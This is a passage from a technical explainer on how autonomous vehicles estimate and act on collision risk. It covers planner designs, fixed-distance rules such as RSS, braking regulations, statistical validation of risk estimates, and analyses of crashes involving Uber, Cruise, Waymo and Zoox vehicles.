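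The altruistic planner did worst on overall risk. It put the ego vehicle in much more danger but did not consistently protect others better than the collective planner. At T-junctions, it came closer to other cars on average (3.6 to 4.0 m) than the egoistic planner did (4.1 m).

The collective planner minimised collective risk, so its good score on that measure is unsurprising. A more basic problem is that it is unclear what it means for two drivers to face different risks from the same crash. The harm can differ, as when a car hits a cyclist. But Tolksdorf and colleagues also let each driver's uncertainty differ, so a driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle is assigned a higher risk even if the cars are equally likely to collide. This higher risk reflects how alarming a manoeuvre would feel, and perhaps how badly the driver might react, rather than a higher probability of collision. The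 researchers also set these uncertainties by hand, and the other cars in the simulations did not react to the ego vehicle.

An earlier planner spread risk according to four ethical principles. Critics objected that the planner applied some of the principles out of context and that the principles can contradict each other. No formula determines how much extra risk a passenger should bear for a stranger, so somebody has to choose the weights, and the collective planner's equal weighting is one such choice.

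### Putting the figure into a planner

A planner can add a penalty for collision risk to its penalties for delay and discomfort, then pick the plan with the lowest total. The weight on risk determines how much delay the planner will accept to reduce it. If a collision counts as much as an hour's delay, the cut-in risk of 0.2 counts as much as a 12-minute delay, so the planner slows down.

When one collision counts as much as an hour of delay, small errors in probability matter. The 0.0013 overlap probability of a car that keeps its lane counts as almost 5 s of delay. Real drivers sideswipe each other far less often than once in 770 overtakes, so the bell curve must overstate the risk here. With a heavier penalty for collisions, the vehicle would hardly overtake at all.

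A planner can instead set a limit on collision probability, called a chance constraint, and pick the quickest or most comfortable plan that stays below it. The limit can apply to each instant or to the whole manoeuvre, and the two differ greatly, as the earlier example of a 0.02 limit at each of 30 steps showed. To guarantee a limit of 0.01 over a manoeuvre of 50 steps, a planner can allow 0.0002 at each step, since the total probability can't exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step. But this rejects a cut-in with a total collision probability of 0.002, well below 0.01, because the sum counts the same collision at every step of the overlap.

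Even a limit on the collision probability of a whole manoeuvre does little to bound the risk of a whole trip. An hour contains 720 manoeuvres of 5 s, so if each had the maximum allowed probability of 0.01, there would be about seven collisions an hour on average. Such a limit is tolerable only because most plans stay far below it and because the vehicle replans before the predicted danger arrives.

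The third use accounts for that replanning. The planner keeps a fallback path ready, such as braking in its own lane, and continues with the preferred plan only while the fallback would still work. In the cut-in case, that leaves the 1.7 s calculated earlier. The collision probability of 0.2 applies only if the ego vehicle never reacts. The decision depends on the probability that remains if the vehicle takes the fallback when needed, which is much lower.

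A strict limit can leave a planner with no permitted path, which roboticists call freezing. This happened to the planner that Xu and colleagues used for comparison. A robot in a dense crowd can safely stop and wait, but a car on a motorway can't, and repeating its last command may be the worst option.

Engineers can avoid this by letting the planner exceed the limit at a steep price. It then minimises

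$$J + w\,s \quad \text{subject to} \quad P \le \delta + s, \quad s \ge 0$$

where $J$ is the ordinary cost of the plan, $\delta$ the limit, $s$ the excess and $w$ a large weight. In the earlier example of the lorry that stops suddenly, a strict planner with a limit of 0.001 would reject both braking (0.3) and steering (0.0013). A planner that can exceed the limit steers.

### Fixed distances instead of probabilities

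Some engineers would keep probabilities out of the safety decision. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017. They argue that nobody can verify a very small crash probability by driving. Showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would mean starting again. They propose specifying how a careful driver behaves and proving that a vehicle behaves that way.

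Their rules include keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where the view is limited. For two cars in one lane, the safe distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car drives at $v_r$, may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car drives at $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$.

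In the cut-in case, a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s² give a safe distance of 41 m. While the other car stays in its lane, the sideways distance is safe and the ego vehicle may pass at full speed, whatever the predicted trajectory. If the car cuts in at 30 m, the ego vehicle must brake by the end of its response time. If the other driver also brakes as hard as possible, the cars may still collide, but under RSS the driver who cut in is responsible.

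Supporters see this as a strength. If everyone followed the rules, nobody would collide, and a vehicle that follows them never causes a crash. It also doesn't stop beside every car that could conceivably swerve. The assumptions are explicit, so a regulator can debate a braking rate of 8 m/s² more easily than the weights of a neural network.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists what a safety model must assume about other road users, such as how hard they may brake or how fast they may move sideways, but leaves the numerical values to developers and regulators. It does not require Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) or any other model.

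Choosing those values still requires probabilities. A limit of 8 m/s² is reasonable only if drivers rarely brake harder, so engineers need to know how often they do. The formula also treats the tracks as exact. In the cut-in case, the safe distance grows by 1.2 m if the other car is 1 m/s slower than measured, and engineers need the covariance to decide how much margin to add. A planner can also combine the two approaches, using probabilities to choose among plans and fixed distances to reject some of them.

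### What regulators ask for

Current braking rules resemble the fixed-distance approach. UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans, Regulation 131 covers it in lorries and buses, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. The Council of the EU listed amendments to all three as open for adoption at a session in June 2026. The figures here are from the texts before that session.

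Regulation 152 requires braking of at least 5 m/s² when a collision is imminent and sets speeds at which the car must avoid a test target. It also requires manufacturers to avoid emergency braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision, but does not specify a permitted false alarm rate. The original version of Regulation 131 did not allow emergency braking in its tests to begin before TTC fell to 3.0 s.

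Regulation 157 has a formula for cut-ins. The vehicle must avoid a collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking,

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed. The other car must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 s and must hold its speed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.2 s. If the other car in the cut-in case drifts at 0.5 m/s, its wheel reaches that point after 2.1 s, when TTC is only 0.9 s. The formula then imposes no duty to avoid the crash, even though the drift was visible for two seconds. Only the general duty to prevent foreseeable and preventable collisions applies.

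The American standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, doesn't require a probability either. It requires cars to brake when a collision is "imminent", but doesn't define the word numerically. In the tests, a car must stop without touching a stationary vehicle from up to 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can wait until TTC is about 1.4 s and still pass at 80 km/h. The target stays within 0.3 m of its line, and no other vehicles may stand within 7.4 m of the test path unless the test calls for them. The tests therefore don't cover the difficult decision in the cut-in case, whether to brake for a car that may stay in its lane.

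The standard limits needless braking in specified tests to less than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) beyond what the driver applies. One test object is a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, which reflects radar strongly. A system that braked needlessly once every 1,000 km would probably pass. Carmakers predicted that the demanding avoidance tests would cause more false braking (*New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say*, Automotive News, 2024).

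Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking. On 24 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The regulator reported that current systems struggle at high speed and in poor light, and asked for data on false braking. The proposal is not final. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls it "an unnecessary delay". *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the regulator had estimated the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. An industry lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025.

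Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted its first international regulation for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, numbered 185, on 28 July. It counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified, so it was still pending in early December. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a parallel text that requires virtual, track and road testing, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Its summary of the requirements gives no collision probability at which a vehicle must brake.

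The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to requiring a probability. Its indicative target is one death per ten million hours of operation. This rate applies to a whole fleet, and a manufacturer could meet it with vehicles that never compute a collision probability.

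## Testing whether estimated risks match what happens

Suppose the ego vehicle computes a collision probability of 0.2 in the cut-in case, brakes, and no collision occurs. The estimate may have been right, or the other driver may have had no plans to change lanes. We can't tell from the recording, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the ego vehicle had stayed at 20 m/s. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit of driving data, because each episode shows the result of only one action.

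The missing outcomes also distort the data that remain. If a vehicle brakes whenever the estimated collision probability exceeds 0.01, its recordings give a fair test only of estimates below 0.01. Few collisions follow higher estimates, because braking prevents them. On a reliability diagram, even perfectly calibrated estimates above 0.01 would look far too high. An engineer who adjusted the software to fit these data would lower the estimates until the vehicle braked too late.

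### Recovering the missing outcome

One remedy is to let a person drive while the software runs without controlling the car. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) calls this silent testing. The project page *Verification and validation* describes trials of it on lane-marking detection and on complete driving systems in cities and on highways.

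Human drivers also avoid collisions, so if the driver brakes when another car cuts in, the recording doesn't show whether a collision would have happened otherwise. The surrounding traffic also responds to the path the car actually took, not the one the software would have chosen. Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, proposed starting a simulation from the recorded scene and letting simulated traffic react to the software's output.

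Silent testing works better for events that depend little on the ego vehicle. Even if the human driver braked, the recording shows whether the other car changed lanes, so it can test the 0.2 probability of a cut-in but not the 0.2 probability of a collision. Some bias remains because braking opens a gap that may make the lane change more likely.

Engineers can also replay a recorded episode with a different action. In the cut-in case, they would keep the other car's recorded path, remove the ego vehicle's braking, and check whether the outlines touch. Zhang and colleagues examined driving world models, networks that generate video of what a vehicle would see after a given action. These models usually receive the recording only up to the moment the action changes, so they may generate a plausible future that omits a car that actually pulled out. They tested two models in the CARLA simulator,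 where they could run the same traffic twice with different ego actions. Neither model's direct predictions matched the simulator's result for the alternative action, but adding evidence from the rest of the original recording brought them closer.

Testing a risk estimate becomes circular if the simulation ignores the rest of the recording. If the simulator draws the other car's behaviour from a predictor that gives cut-ins a probability of 0.2, one simulated case in five will end in a collision, regardless of how often real drivers cut in. Keeping the recorded path avoids this but ignores how the other driver would have reacted. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their method to about the first second after the change, but the collision in the cut-in case is 3.0 s away.

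Another option is to score only predictions that look so short a time ahead that the vehicle can hardly change the outcome. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling and colleagues scored the robot's estimated risk for the next step only, 0.05 s ahead. Such a short step mainly tests the estimates of current positions rather than the predictions of movement. In the cut-in case, the gap closes by only 0.5 m in that time. The researchers also report averaging their figures over successful runs. If this includes the risk scores, they leave out the failed runs, which made up more than half of the total in one setting.

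Engineers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by instead estimating the probability of a collision if the vehicle responds as it normally does. Every drive then has an outcome to compare with the estimate, but collisions are so rare that the test needs a very large number of cases.

### How many cases a test needs

If each of $N$ independent trials has a collision probability $p$, the chance of seeing no collisions is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest probability that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

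$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$. Dividing it by Xu and colleagues' 100 clean trials gives the 3% limit mentioned earlier. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent rule for road tests. The distance to drive without an event is $-\ln\alpha$ divided by the highest acceptable rate, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous.

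The number of cases needed to test a stated risk of one in a million depends on what the test should show. All three rows use 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Independent cases | Collisions expected at the stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| The true risk is no higher than stated | 3 million, all without a collision | 3 |
| The true risk is within about a factor of two | 10 million | 10 |
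| The true risk is within 10% | 380 million | 380 |

A vehicle with half the permitted risk would still fail the test in the first row 78% of the time, because it would have at least one collision in 3 million cases. If engineers extended the test to 4.7 million cases after a single collision, a vehicle whose risk is exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. One collision in 4.7 million cases would normally support the same limit, but the extension gives the vehicle a second chance to pass. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test this way. Engineers can check the results repeatedly if they use a sequential test, but they must choose the stopping rule beforehand.

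A limit of one in a million may not be strict enough, because *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at any one moment of driving between one in a billion and one in a million. At one in a billion, the first row would require 3 billion cases.

### Why successive moments are not separate cases

A vehicle that estimates its collision risk ten times a second produces about 3 million estimates in 83 hours, but these estimates are not all independent. A possible cut-in that develops over 3 s produces 30 estimates, all with the same outcome. If the other car stays in its lane, the test counts that driver's one decision as 30 successes.

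If each encounter contains $m$ moments whose outcomes have a correlation $\rho$, then $N$ moments carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With 30 moments and a correlation of 1, the 3 million estimates shrink to 100,000 encounters. The upper limit after a clean test is then 30 in a million instead of one in a million.

Encounters can also depend on each other. The 83 hours might include only two rainy evenings, and a fault that appears on wet roads would affect every encounter on both evenings. Assessors can allow for this by resampling whole drives or days when they calculate the uncertainty of a result.

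### Reaching rare collisions

Splitting a rare event into two more frequent ones reduces the number of cases needed to test its estimated risk. Suppose dangerous cut-ins occur in at most one encounter in 10,000. To show that they cause a collision in at most one encounter in a million, testers must show that the vehicle collides in at most one dangerous cut-in in 100. This requires about 370 dangerous cut-ins without a collision if the two estimates share the permitted 5% error equally. The calculation excludes collisions that begin in any other way.

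**Near-misses.** Extreme value theory fits a curve to the most extreme values in a dataset and extends it to values that nobody has observed. For traffic, researchers often take the lowest TTC in each encounter and treat a TTC of zero as a crash. If a near-miss is any encounter with a TTC below $u$, the chance that it is a crash is

$$P = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the curve and $\xi$ its shape. If the term in brackets is negative, the chance is zero. The result is extremely sensitive to the shape. With $u$ at 1.5 s and $\sigma$ at 0.4 s, a shape of −0.20 makes one near-miss in 1,000 a crash, −0.25 makes it one in 65,000, and −0.27 makes crashes impossible.

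*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) applied this method to five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. The researchers simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, using either a rule-based driver model or a network trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. With the network and a separate curve for each run, the average prediction fell within the 95% interval around the real crash rate at all five junctions. Pooling the runs reduced this to three junctions. The rule-based model gave no usable prediction above zero.

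This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years, which made the intervals wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. The shape estimates were unstable, ranging from −0.42 to −0.04 across repeated simulations of one junction. The researchers also extrapolated from a morning rush hour to all 8,760 hours of the year. As printed, their formula appears to omit the number of near-misses per hour, which should multiply the chance of a crash per near-miss.

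Autonomous vehicles can record near-misses on real roads. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes work by Anis and colleagues, who estimated crash risk from the sensor data of such vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The method assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the process that produces near-misses. This may not hold for an autonomous vehicle, because it brakes early for road users it detects but may hit an undetected pedestrian without slowing. If the near-misses come from the vehicle's own tracks, the data also omit close calls with undetected pedestrians.

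**Importance sampling.** Engineers can also reweight whole encounters, as described earlier for single paths. Suppose sudden cut-ins occur in one encounter in 10,000 and lead to a collision 1% of the time. Ordinary simulation needs 100 million encounters to produce 100 collisions. If the simulator makes one encounter in ten a cut-in, 100,000 encounters are enough, and each collision counts as 1/1,000 of a collision. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a traffic simulator that also produces more crashes per mile without biasing the estimated crash rate.

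The estimate is proportional to the assumed frequency of cut-ins, so if real drivers cut in twice as often as assumed, the true risk is twice the estimate. The 90,000 ordinary encounters in this example also keep roughly their full weight. Even if none of them ends in a collision, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 33 in a million on their risk, far above the one in a million estimated for cut-ins.

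**Reconstructed crashes.** Researchers used the 658 reconstructed crashes described in an earlier section to test whether a risk formula gave high values shortly before impact. Such a test can't show how often a crash follows a high value, because the researchers chose the mix of crashes and ordinary conflicts. Changing the mix alone can greatly change precision, as it did for RiskMonitor. The test also relies on the reconstructions being accurate and on autonomous vehicles crashing in similar ways to human drivers.

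*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which retrieves real crash records that suit the current scene and uses them to guide simulated road users. The paper's premise is that existing generators often leave out drivers' emergency responses, which makes the simulated collisions too aggressive. For example, if half of drivers would abandon a cut-in on seeing the ego vehicle, leaving out that response would double the simulated collision rate.

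A simulation that produces realistic near-misses can still have an unrealistic crash rate. In Liu and colleagues' study, the learned model produced 27 collisions in five simulated hours at the Leeds junction with the most real crashes. That rate equals 47,304 collisions a year, compared with 2.67 a year in reality.

### Open-loop and closed-loop results

An open-loop test uses recorded traffic, which cannot respond to the ego vehicle. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks rank the planners in the same order.

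| Open-loop measure | Planners | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded human path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM's collision measure | 8 | 0.45 |
| NAVSIM's progress measure | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM's total score | 8 | 0.90 |

A shorter distance is better, so a negative correlation is expected, but this one is too weak to rule out chance. The closed-loop score also depends on how much of the route a planner completes, and the eight planners' collision scores, all between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, differed too little to rank them meaningfully. The 0.45 therefore does not show that open-loop tests are bad at predicting collisions. The planner with the best collision score came fifth in the closed-loop test. The researchers attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also write that the protocol they used for these planners scores speed separately.

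*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a compromise, testing planners on synthetic views of recorded scenes. The resulting scores correlated strongly with closed-loop results, and the method took less computation than an 8-second closed-loop simulation, which runs the planner 80 times.

Closed-loop results depend on how the simulated road users behave. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-based cars in a common benchmark with cars driven by learned models. The table shows scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes.

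| Planner | Score with rule-based cars | Score with learned cars |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed human driving | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 60.3 | 73.4 |

The rule-based cars follow the centre of their lane and respond only to the vehicle ahead, so they may drive into an ego vehicle that approaches from the side. This probably explains why human driving scored poorly in scenes that the same drivers had handled on real roads.

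The learned cars aren't a neutral standard either, because they and PlanTF both learned from recorded human driving, and similar driving behaviour may raise PlanTF's score. The simulation also lets only the most relevant cars react, while the others replay the recording, which favours planners that stay close to the recorded human path.

Simulated drivers that react unrealistically bias a test of risk estimates. If they always give way, a correct collision probability of 0.2 will look too high, and if they never do, it may look too low. An assessor can run the same test with two different driver models to see how much the result depends on the choice of model.

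### A procedure for an assessor

Most steps in the risk calculation can be tested against common events, without waiting for crashes.

1. Before looking at any data, fix the software version, the definition of a collision, the horizon, the ego vehicle's assumed plan and the pass limits. Count each encounter as one case.
2. To test the tracks, drive past cars, cyclists and pedestrians that carry precise positioning equipment. Compare the actual errors with the stated covariances, and count undetected road users separately.
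3. To test the predictions, use recordings that played no part in training. Check how often road users are inside the stated 90% regions after 1, 3 and 5 s. With 400 independent encounters, the measured share is accurate to about 3 percentage points.
4. To test the manoeuvre probabilities, run the software silently and group cars by their stated probability of cutting in. Checking a probability of 0.2 to within 0.04 takes about 400 encounters, and checking 0.02 to within 0.005 takes about 3,000.
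5. To test the geometry, give the collision formula and a whole-path sampler the same predicted distribution and compare the results. Then halve the time step, which should hardly change the collision probability. This test needs no road data.
6. To test the alarms, measure missed hazards on a closed track with soft targets, and false alarms per hour during silent driving in ordinary traffic.
7. Test the complete system on real recordings and in closed-loop simulation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test of each kind. Road driving comes last but remains necessary, since Betschinske and colleagues found no alternative that could fully replace it.

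The complete system can fail even if every part passes its own test, because errors in different parts may coincide. Rain, for example, can increase tracking errors and make other drivers less predictable at the same time, and an average over all weather would hide this. The assessor should therefore report every result by type of road user and scene.

Dividing the data this way makes false failures likely. Four types of road user, five kinds of scene and three kinds of weather make 60 groups. If each group has a 5% chance of failing a calibration test by bad luck, about three will fail even if the software is sound. For the upper limits on collision probability to hold in all 60 groups at once with 95% confidence, the 3/N rule must become 7.1/N. After 200 collision-free encounters with cyclists at junctions in heavy rain, the assessor could say only that the collision probability in such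 encounters is below about 3.5%.

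## Crashes traced to errors in perception and prediction

The best-documented crashes of autonomous vehicles happened in rare situations. In one case, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The main source for each crash is either an official investigation or a recall report. Manufacturers write recall reports themselves and must file them with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, after finding a safety defect. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means updating the software in its own cars.

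None of these documents gives a collision probability, so the risk figures below are inferences from the predictions that the software made.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's test software was driving through Tempe, Arizona, at about 20 m/s (45 mph), the same speed as the ego vehicle in the cut-in case. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructed the final seconds from the vehicle's data. The table's last column adds the collision risk that each prediction implies.

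| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Implied collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | Near 0 |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still, outside the SUV's path | Near 0 |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still | Near 0 |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane | Near 0 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above | Near 0 |
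| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still | Near 0 |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane | Near 0 |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane | Low, because the SUV planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Moves into the SUV's path | Near 1 |

The sensors worked, and the software tracked her until the impact, but it made errors in predicting her path from that track. Whenever her classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it had no motion to extrapolate. It also treated every unknown object as stationary. It could predict that a person would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had continually classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

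A much simpler constant-velocity predictor would have done better. The pedestrian covered roughly 9 m between the first detection and the impact, at about 1.6 m/s. By 4.2 s before impact, the lidar had tracked her for a full second. With the tracking errors assumed in the cut-in case, a constant-velocity forecast made then would have been off by about 1.3 m when she reached the SUV's 4.1 m wide lane. At 3.9 s before impact, the SUV was still 74 m away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

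The system could have detected the error while driving by comparing its earlier forecasts with the pedestrian's new positions. One second after it forecast that she would stay still, she was about 1.6 m from the predicted position. Its repeated changes in how it classified her were also a warning. Ordinary driving had not revealed the problem, even though Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

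The braking logic then used up the remaining time. With 1.2 s left before impact, stopping before the woman required about 8.4 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². The software also began its one-second pause, which Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the system relied on the operator to intervene, but she had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. When the second ended, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at about 17 m/s (39 mph), and she died at the scene.

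Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s, if the brakes had reached that level at once. Uber's system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, so it ignored the benefit of a slower impact, as does the simple cost rule in the section on braking.

The SUV also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They still suggest that a system that reacts only in the last 1.4 s can perform better than a more sophisticated one whose predictions are wrong.

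After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track history when the classification changes. Uber also allowed maximum braking to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

### Cruise's unprotected left turn, 2022

Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, described its crash of 3 June 2022 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). One of its cars began an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car's software predicted that the other car would turn right into its path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its turn. The other car instead left its lane, drove straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

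Here the wrong mode probability affected the comparison between plans. Suppose the software gave the other car a 0.9 probability of turning right and 0.1 of driving straight, and that braking would lead to a collision only if the car drove straight, while continuing would lead to one only if it turned right. The computed collision risk would then be 0.1 for braking and 0.9 for continuing. If the front-end collision that Cruise's software predicted was twice as harmful as the one that happened, braking would have the lower expected harm whenever the probability of a right turn was above one third.

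So a well-calibrated predictor might also have braked. Cruise argued that its car chose the option with the least potential for a serious collision, and the police put most of the blame on the other driver. But Cruise determined that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash, which suggests that the car had a better option.

The oncoming car's speed was evidence against a right turn. A car can take a curve with a 12 m radius at about 7 m/s if its sideways acceleration is 4 m/s². Slowing from 40 mph (18 m/s) to 7 m/s takes 23 m, even when braking at 6 m/s². If the oncoming car was less than 23 m from the corner and still not braking, the software should have sharply reduced the probability of a right turn, regardless of the lane markings. Cruise gave no distances, so it is unclear how early this check would have worked.

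Cruise suspended unprotected left turns and reduced the area where its cars operated. On 6 July, it released software with better predictions. It reported one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, so an average accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

### Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023

On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus, with front and rear sections joined by a flexible coupling, pulled out from a stop ahead of a Cruise car in San Francisco. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software at first perceived both sections, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. When the bus then slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

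The car used the assumed motion of a section of the bus it could not see instead of the measured motion of the section directly ahead. If the car expected the bus to keep its speed, the estimated time to collision (TTC) would have been long or infinite while the real gap was closing.

The rear section's own track contained the data needed to correct the forecast. If the bus slowed at 2 m/s², for example, a constant-speed forecast would have been wrong by 1 m after one second and 4 m after two. Because the two sections were coupled, the front couldn't keep driving away while the rear stopped, so the software could have used the rear's deceleration to correct its estimate for the front. As a safeguard, it could also have computed a second TTC from the measured motion of the nearest surface, without assuming what that surface belonged to.

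Cruise had introduced the faulty feature in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, so release testing failed as well as prediction. Cruise updated all its vehicles two days after the crash and told NHTSA that the problem would not recur, but did not describe the technical change.

### Two Waymo cars and one towed pickup, 2023

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, towing a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records that both contacts happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

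Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo did not publish the predicted path, but the software may have expected the pickup to travel along its own axis, as vehicles normally do. At 10 m/s, a pickup angled 20 degrees to the road would then seem to be moving sideways at 3.4 m/s and about to leave the lane. Both the predicted overlap and the collision probability would soon disappear.

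This resembles the heading error described in the section on tracking, except that the measured heading may well have been correct. The error was in assuming that a vehicle moves in the direction it points. The tracker could have caught this by comparing the pickup's heading with its direction of motion. Assuming the same errors as in the cut-in case, one second of successive positions would give the pickup's sideways speed to within about 0.27 m/s, which is more than accurate enough to rule out 3.4 m/s. Heading and direction of motion differ only briefly in an ordinary turn or skid, but here they differed the whole time.

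Both cars ran the same software and made the same assumption. If random measurement noise had caused the first collision, a second within minutes would have been very unlikely, because the noise would have been different for the second car. When one car in a fleet of 444 such cars misjudges an unusual vehicle, the others are therefore likely to misjudge it too.

Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. It did not say how the new software predicts the motion of towed vehicles.

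### Zoox in Las Vegas, 2025

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. After the collision, Zoox explained the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). When a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, a robotaxi travelling above 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction, and by the time the other car had stopped, it was too late to avoid a collision.

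The software had therefore detected the hazard and predicted that the car would enter the road. It presumably chose a path through the space it expected the car to leave free. If it gave the car a 0.99 probability of continuing, the computed risk of that path was about 0.01. With a probability of 0.8, the risk would have been 0.2, and slowing down early would have looked much better.

Zoox found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. One would expect this if the robotaxi also made wrong predictions at lower speeds but had time to correct them. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 36 m to stop from 40 mph and 22 m from 30 mph.

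A calibration test on creeping cars could have revealed this error with little data and no crashes. Suppose the software gives such cars a 0.99 probability of continuing, but one in five stops. In 20 recorded encounters, about four cars would stop, whereas the software's figure implies that even one stop is unlikely. As with other rare manoeuvres, creeping cars have to be tested separately.

Zoox suspended its driverless service and resumed it two days later where speeds stayed below 40 mph. It had updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April.

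### Recalls in 2026

The closest case from 2026 involves Avride, which tests autonomous cars in Texas with a human operator on board. In May, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes, one with a reported minor injury (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Videos showed Avride's cars failing to slow for vehicles ahead, hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane, and, in many of the crashes, changing lanes into other vehicles.

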